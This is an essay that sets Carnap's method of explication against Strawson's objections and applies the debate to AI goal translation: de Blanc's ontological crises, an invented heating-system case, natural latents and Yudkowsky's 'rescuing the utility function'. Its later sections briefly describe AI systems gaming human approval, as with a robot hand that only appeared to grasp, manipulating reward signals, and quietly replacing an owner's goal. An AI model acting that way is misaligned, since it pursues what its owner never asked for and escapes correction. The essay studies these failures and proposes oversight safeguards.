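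The charge of changing the subject seldom applies to this inquiry. In Pinder's example, it would apply to a philosopher who replaced the concept of knowledge with that of truth. A claim can be true without anyone having thought of it, so the new concept does not classify states of people. Pinder finds it hard to imagine a serious philosopher doing this.

He thinks one philosopher can pursue all three questions, though she will probably have to explicate knowledge differently for each. He does not think the three cover everything philosophers ask, and allows that questions about how people ought to act may not fit any of them. A philosopher who works on several questions has to keep track of which one she has answered. If the reliabilist concept proves useful in a classification, that does not show that it solves the puzzle of the man in the armchair.

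### Whether a solution must include a diagnosis

Pinder's distinctions show that Strawson and Carnap were often talking about different inquiries. But they also disagreed about the man in the armchair, since only Strawson thought a solution must include a diagnosis. Schroeder and Preston prefer the descriptive method, but they do not regard either approach as obviously superior, and they praise Carnap for being equally tolerant.

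The dispute is partly about what to call a solution, but both sides also have reason to care whether the problem will come back. Suppose the man accepts the reliabilist definition and then asks whether his eyesight is reliable. He could touch the armchair or ask his wife whether she sees it too, but he could dream that he had done either. The reliabilist will answer that if he is awake, these checks are reliable, and so he knows their results too. The man will probably find this as unsatisfying as the answer he got about the armchair. If someone had explained to him that he was confusing knowing something with being able to prove that he knew it, he could have recognised the same confusion here.

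Someone who changes concepts without a diagnosis may repeat the old mistake with the new concept, so Carnap has his own reason to want a diagnosis. That reason is stronger for some concepts than for others. Hardly anyone needs to know to the second when late afternoon ends, so people lose little by avoiding that puzzle. They can't so easily avoid asking what they know and how they know it.

### Whether science or the inquiry at hand should measure fruitfulness

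Carnap measured a concept's fruitfulness by how many laws or theorems people could state with it. The 2006 definition of "planet" does not fit this measure well. Pinder thinks it was fruitful because it helped astronomers classify bodies in space in a principled way, not because it appears in laws. Astronomers had also considered a definition that did not require a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood. That definition was simpler and about equally exact, but it would have made both Pluto and Eris planets. We have to know what astronomers wanted the word for to see why they preferred the 2006 definition.

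Pinder reports that Philip Kitcher argued in 2008 that Carnap's measure of fruitfulness is "deeply problematic for the biological, earth and human sciences". Kitcher proposed asking instead whether a concept helps people answer significant questions. For example, a biologist who defines "gene" might want to know how to find the genes in a fully sequenced genome, or whether people can speak of a "gene for" some trait without implying that genes alone determine it. Joshua Shepherd and James Justus objected that Carnap's measure is also unsuitable for normative concepts, such as those of ethics. Dutilh Novaes and Reck proposed measuring fruitfulness by the new knowledge a concept leads to.

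Pinder generalises these proposals by tying fruitfulness to whatever aims led a theorist to introduce the concept. He thinks this removes the need to distinguish explicata built for science from those built to resemble ordinary concepts. If a philosopher wants to illuminate an ordinary concept, and can do so only with an explicatum that closely resembles it, that resemblance is part of what makes the explicatum fruitful.

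The wider measure of fruitfulness gives defenders of explication only limited help, because it makes Strawson's demand part of the method. If the aim is to solve the man's puzzle, a new concept is fruitful only if it helps to explain what misled him. A reliabilist concept that simply replaces the old one then fails Carnap's own requirement of fruitfulness, however useful it is elsewhere. A concept's fruitfulness in science also does not guarantee that it will be fruitful in philosophy.

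However, the wider measure answers much of a complaint by Schroeder and Preston. They say that Carnap judged concepts by specifically scientific virtues without showing that these virtues should govern philosophical problems, and without asking whether people had good reasons to keep a concept vague. A defender who measures fruitfulness by the inquiry at hand can agree that some inquiries need a vague concept. For example, a doctor who tells a patient to call if the pain gets "much worse" would not help by defining the phrase in numbers the patient can't measure.

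If every inquirer chooses the measure, anyone can declare their own concept a success. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, also widens Carnap's notion of fruitfulness but keeps the ideal of a common standard for judging concepts in different fields. He proposes that an explicatum must be similar to the explicandum and have explicit rules of use to count as an explicatum at all. People then judge how good it is by its sharpness, connectedness, fruitfulness, intersubjectivity and simplicity. He tries the standard out on the concept *democratic*. A common standard lets outsiders criticise a concept that its makers find useful. But a reliabilist definition could be sharp, simple and well connected with other concepts and still leave the man in the armchair puzzled, so the standard can't replace asking what he wanted to know.

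### Whether explication is an act or a process

Strawson's extra-systematic remarks are part of explication if explication is a process, but not if it is only the act of introducing or replacing a concept. Pinder considers the choice "little more than theoretical bookkeeping", and the man needs the explanation either way.

The choice matters more when people revise a concept several times. Elgin argues in *Iterative Explication* that people often improve concepts through a series of explications, each building on the last and preparing the way for the next. A philosopher may then compare each new concept only with the one just before it, and small differences can add up. Suppose philosophers and psychologists revised the concept of knowledge as follows.

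1. They begin with the ordinary concept.
2. They replace it with true belief that a person has formed in a reliable way.
3. To include what people's senses register without their noticing, they drop the requirement of belief. The new concept is true information that a person has acquired in a reliable way.
4. To study how the mind works when it makes mistakes, they drop the requirement of truth. They are left with information that a person has acquired in a way that is usually reliable.

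Each concept applies in most of the cases the previous one covered, and someone studying the mind could defend each change as an improvement. Yet the last concept is close to tacit knowledge, the clearest example of a replacement that changes the subject. A series of changes can therefore meet Carnap's similarity requirement at every step and still change the subject overall. Even if the process includes comparing the concepts, philosophers have to decide which ones to compare. Someone studying the mind may need to compare only the last two, but the man in the armchair needs to compare the last concept with the one he started from.

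## When a goal given to an AI system is translated

An engineer who builds an AI system to keep a room warm must turn that aim into an objective exact enough for a machine to follow. This is an explication, and the engineer can reconsider it if the results look wrong. Later the system may learn a better model of the world in which nothing corresponds exactly to "warm room". It must then restate its objective in the new model's terms, and may do so without consulting anyone. If it restates the objective badly, it will pursue something its owner never asked for.

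### From a vague aim to an exact objective

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four requirements to intelligence, a concept that AI researchers would like to make exact. Chen wants a definition for comparing AI systems with one another and with people, and considers six candidates, which are scores on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Chen prefers prediction, but thinks it leaves out how predictions lead to useful behaviour. Chen therefore proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

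Chen would expect "intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we compare two machines or two people, because otherwise one word would stand for two concepts. This is close to Strawson's worry about changing the subject. Carnap's method deals with it fairly well here, because anyone can check how a proposed definition ranks people and machines they know, and object if the ranking is absurd.

A training objective needs more care than a definition used for comparisons, because training can reward the very cases where the exact concept differs from the old one. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Its trainers relied on the approval of people watching it on video, who sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their viewpoint it seemed to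 be holding it. Approval might match real grasping in most cases, and so meet Carnap's similarity requirement, but still reward the wrong behaviour. The trainers knew what grasping was, however, so they could recognise the fault once they saw it.

### De Blanc's method

An agent's ontology is the set of objects, states and properties in its model of the world. Its utility function assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. If the agent replaces the model, the function may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagined an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

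Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent that seeks a reward signal may manipulate it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that revises its beliefs about causes while utility remains a separate variable in its model, and calls it "perhaps reasonable" to assume that the agent can always observe this variable. A woman may always be able to tell how happy she is, but a system that heats a room for her has to get the variable's value from somewhere, such as a button she presses, and de Blanc's objection then applies to the button.

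De Blanc proposed a way to translate the goal instead. In his models, the world is in one of a finite number of states, which the agent cannot see directly. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends partly on chance, and the agent receives a signal that depends on that state. The possible actions and signals are the same in both models.

He looked for a map, φ, from each state of the new model to the old one. It need not pick out a single old state and can give a probability for each. If U is the old utility function, the value of a new state s is

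U′(s) = the sum, over all old states t, of φ(t given s) × U(t)

For example, if s corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, and those states have values 1 and 0 respectively, then s has the value 0.7.

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduced a second map from the old model to the new one, and tested how well each model could stand in for the other:

1. Take a state of the new model and translate it into the old model.
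2. Work out what a given action would lead to there.
3. Translate the result back.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts for the same action.

He ran the same test in the opposite direction and also compared what the models predict the agent will observe. (The matrix sizes in his printed formula for these observations don't match, but his text describes the comparison correctly.) He measured each difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and large when one gives a low probability to something to which the other gives a high probability. The best pair of maps minimizes the total difference.

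De Blanc required the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone had labelled the states. If the designer called a state "warm", that name plays no part in the translation, which depends only on how the state behaves in the model.

### A corridor that is longer than expected

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

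A simple search program started from random maps and repeatedly made small improvements. It reached several different results, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. The third column below gives the values for his goal. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, that of standing in the third of the original four places.

| New place | Corresponding old place | Goal: right end | Goal: third place |
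|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, which de Blanc thought was intuitively correct. He also observed that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the two ends, but by his own figures, translating the new middle place into the old model and back returns us to the middle with a probability of only 0.28.

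The example is easy because the agent can see the right end in both models. De Blanc mentioned another possible answer, though he considered it a stretch, that the agent should stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it had thought. That answer would be correct if the programmer had chosen the last place because there is a charging point three steps from the left wall, at the fourth of the five places. "At the right end" and "three steps from the left wall" described the same place in the old model, so that model's structure doesn't show which of them the programmer cared about.

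De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies to only one class of models, and the calculation is impractical for large models. He left open what to do when an agent gets new sensors, when the two models divide time differently, or when quantities vary continuously.

### A warm room with four states

A smaller, invented case shows the difficulty more clearly. A heating system's old model has two states, "warm room" with value 1 and "cold room" with value 0. Its new model has four states because it records both the temperature and how the room feels to the woman who lives there.

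| Temperature | How the room feels | Value by temperature | Value by feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Warm | 1 | 1 |
| High | Cold | 1 | 0 |
| Low | Warm | 0 | 1 |
| Low | Cold | 0 | 0 |

In every past case, the room felt warm when the temperature was high and cold when it was low. The two translations therefore agree on all of these cases and conflict only on the two new states. If the woman has a chill, she may feel cold in a room at 25 °C. A system that translates her goal by temperature will leave the heating as it is, while one that translates it by feeling will turn the heating up. She might also have wanted both the temperature and the feeling, or been satisfied with either, and these goals fit the past cases equally well.

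The mixed states used to be what Quine called don't-cares, because they never occurred. The system can now produce them, so the woman can no longer ignore them.

We can see how de Blanc's method would fill the gap if the system has a thermometer and a button for the woman's reports. Suppose that in the old model the thermometer is wrong 1% of the time and the reports are wrong 5% of the time, and that in the new model both are always right about what they measure. The thermometer reads high and the woman reports feeling cold. The old model allows two explanations:

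- The room is warm and the report is wrong. In a warm room, these readings have a probability of 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495.
- The room is cold and the thermometer is wrong. In a cold room, they have a probability of 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095.

If we judge a map only by how well it matches the models' observations, the best map treats this new state as a warm room, with value 1. If we swap the error rates, the value becomes 0. If the rates are equal, every value from 0 to 1 fits equally well. So the method assigns the value indicated by whichever instrument was more reliable in the old model. But we can't infer from a thermometer's reliability whether its owner cares about the temperature or about feeling warm.

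Asking her would help. Lang and Forré show how much a person's answers can settle, assuming that the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. Let a be the weight of a high temperature and b the weight of feeling warm. The past cases imply only that a + b = 1. If the woman says that a hot room in which she feels cold is worth nothing, then a = 0 and b = 1, and we know her goal. One answer is enough because the assumption excludes some goals. If she wanted both features together, a room with either one alone would be worth 0, and no weights that add up to 1 give that result.

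Someone who watched the system instead of asking its owner would have the same problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three would make it run the same way. In a discussion of *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification*, one participant asked where information about our values would come from if a machine could learn the right translation from a limited set of answers to factual questions. In the warm room example, any rule that chooses between the translations has to add something the past cases don't contain.

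### Whether the goal refers to something in the world

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function was written for coins with shapes and colours, so the program crashes when the function is given a list of particles.

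One of his readers replied that such a goal was about the real world all along. A process led from the world to the robot's model, and another led from the model to a judgement of value. Joining the two gives us a way to evaluate the world itself, which we can keep using when the model changes. This resembles Kripke and Putnam's view that a word can keep its reference while people's beliefs about the thing change. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies a theory of this kind to the content of AI systems.

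The view works well for diamonds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Its programmers think of atoms as basic, but the machine later discovers that atoms have parts. It seems obvious that the machine should now count nuclei with six protons as carbon. If "carbon" always referred to the stuff with those nuclei, the goal has not changed.

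The same article explains why designers can't simply forbid the machine to change its model. A machine that can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms still has to account for quantum experiments, and its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics. It would then choose its actions for their effect on diamonds outside the simulation, and nobody knows what it would do to our world.

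But appealing to reference leaves some cases undecided. Some carbon atoms have two extra neutrons, and the machine has to decide whether diamonds made of them count. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental abilities. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of those abilities has also decided how to treat chimpanzees. High temperature and the feeling of warmth were both present whenever the woman called the room warm, so past usage gives "warm room" two equally good referents. McDowell argues in *Externalism without Essentialism* that without Kripke's belief in essences, Putnam could not guarantee that scientific terms keep their reference when theories change.

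Some goals also come to refer to something else when one agent copies them from another. *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* raises this problem for human values that refer to the person who has them. If a machine copied word for word the woman's wish that "my room" be warm, it might heat the cupboard where it is installed.

### When a concept is sure to have a counterpart

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when we can know in advance that a concept will have a counterpart in another agent's model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them by different hidden variables. Bob's variable has to account for the whole connection between the observations. Alice can then be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if it meets two conditions:

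1. Given its value, neither observation carries any further information about the other.
2. Either observation is enough to determine its value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those in a distant one, and we can estimate it precisely from any small region. Anything Bob uses to explain the connection between two regions must contain the information they share, including the temperature. The second condition is necessary because Bob might use the complete state of one region as his variable, and he can work out the temperature from that only if one region is enough.

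If designers state a goal in terms of such a variable, any later model that meets Wentworth and Lorell's assumptions can express it. But suitable variables do not always exist, and the proof doesn't show how to find the variable's counterpart inside a particular system.

The guarantee also does not cover the warm room, where the two observations are the thermometer reading and the woman's report. These always agreed in the past, so "warm" meets both conditions in the old model. But the new model predicts that they will sometimes disagree, and the guarantee applies only when the two models make the same predictions.

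The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose both models assign a 1% probability to temperature and feeling disagreeing, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, and that warm and cold are otherwise equally common. Someone who knows the temperature then has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about how the room feels, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, so by this measure the two are nearly the same variable. The error is small because such disagreements are rare, but the system's own actions can make them common. For instance, it might hold the room at 25 °C all winter while the woman has a chill, and count every hour as a success.

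### Adopting the nearest workable substitute

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks us to imagine people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should value the motion as they had valued the warmth, rather than conclude that warmth does not exist and that nothing they cared about is real. His general rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X.

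He offers this as advice on what to value, not as a claim about what people had meant by "warmth". He accepts that someone who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent, but he argues that people who are still undecided will not find it sensible to end up valuing nothing. Like Quine, he keeps the role a concept played without claiming to have found its hidden meaning.

The rule gives a clear answer if X turns out to be one thing. Yudkowsky admits that the case would be harder if people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single kind of warmth. They might go on valuing both, or learning of the difference might change what they want. The warm room is one of these harder cases.

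Yudkowsky also doubts that the nearest substitute is always the right one. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that they valued this fluid. When they learn that it doesn't exist, they could look for the thing most like it, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky would rather they went back to the liking for warmth they had before they heard of caloric, and applied that to the motion of particles.

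This is good advice for people, who still enjoy a warm fire whatever they believe about physics. It is less useful for a machine whose programmers told it only to maximise caloric. The programmers liked warmth but left that out of the instructions, so the machine may have no earlier liking to go back to.

### Whether there is a correct translation at all

Wei Dai thought people avoid ontological crises mostly by not translating. They keep their everyday model, which contains objects such as persons and pains, and use physics only where it helps with a particular prediction, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. This is like a partial explication, where a theorist keeps both concepts in use. Dai doubted this approach would still work in a future where someone might have a huge number of copies of themselves.

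He also raised the possibility that the set of solutions "may just be null". Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices, so they will accept a translation of their values only if some principle supports it. But our everyday model evolved without any plan, so there may be no principled way to restate what we value in that model in terms of particles.

A reader objected that the problem has too many solutions rather than none, unless we insist that only one translation can be correct. The warm room example fits both descriptions, because several translations agree with every past case but nothing in the old goal makes one of them correct. Whether we say there are too many solutions or none depends on whether we are willing to choose. The woman can choose, since it's her room. If the system chooses for her, the result's fit with her past behaviour doesn't by itself give her a reason to accept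 it.

### How far the comparison with Strawson holds

De Blanc, Yudkowsky and Wei Dai do not mention Strawson, so the comparison is ours. The closest parallel is with his requirement that someone explain how an exact concept relates to the ordinary one. De Blanc's map φ relates every new state to the old ones, but it does not meet this requirement, because the explanation has to describe the owner's concept. The map describes only the old model, which already simplified what she wanted.

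Strawson's demand for a diagnosis applies less easily here. The man in the armchair wanted to know why an argument had misled him, but the woman wants to be warm. She gets what she asked for even if the system translates her goal correctly by luck. Carnap's comparison of the pocketknife and the microtome therefore fits her case better than the man's, because she wants a tool that works. A diagnosis would still be useful to her. If someone explains that "warm room" covered two things that had always gone together, she knows what to specify next time.

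A philosopher who replaces a concept can also decide that the old question wasn't worth asking and take up a new one, as the astronomers did with "planet". The system may lack that authority, because it is pursuing the woman's goal. If it replaces her goal with one that fits its new model better, it has disobeyed her, even if the new goal is clearer and more useful for stating laws. Carnap's tolerance allows people to choose a language for their own purposes, but it doesn't allow a heating system to choose the woman's purposes for her.

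The system could ask its owner or its programmers when a translation is uncertain. In the warm room, one question might be enough. Arbital points out that the system also has to translate the word "programmer". If its instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not be able to find anyone to ask. The owner may also have no answer ready, because the question had never come up. Her answer would then be partly a new decision, though one she is entitled to make.

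The philosopher also still understands the ordinary word "know" after years of using a reliabilist definition, so he can check whether the two agree about a new case. An AI system may delete its old model when it adopts a better one. De Blanc's method needs both models, so nobody could then use it to check or repair the translation. If the system learned the new model from experience, de Blanc notes, the programmers may not understand it well enough to assign values to its states by hand. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page warns that changes of this kind "could go undetected until they go wrong".

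Designers can restore some of the philosopher's advantages. They can have the system store its old model and original instructions, and report any new state on which reasonable translations disagree before it acts to bring that state about. The heating system would then ask the woman about the two mixed states while they are still rare. This safeguard would not help with a conflict that neither model can represent. If neither records that the air is too dry for her, comparing them will not prompt the system to ask about it.
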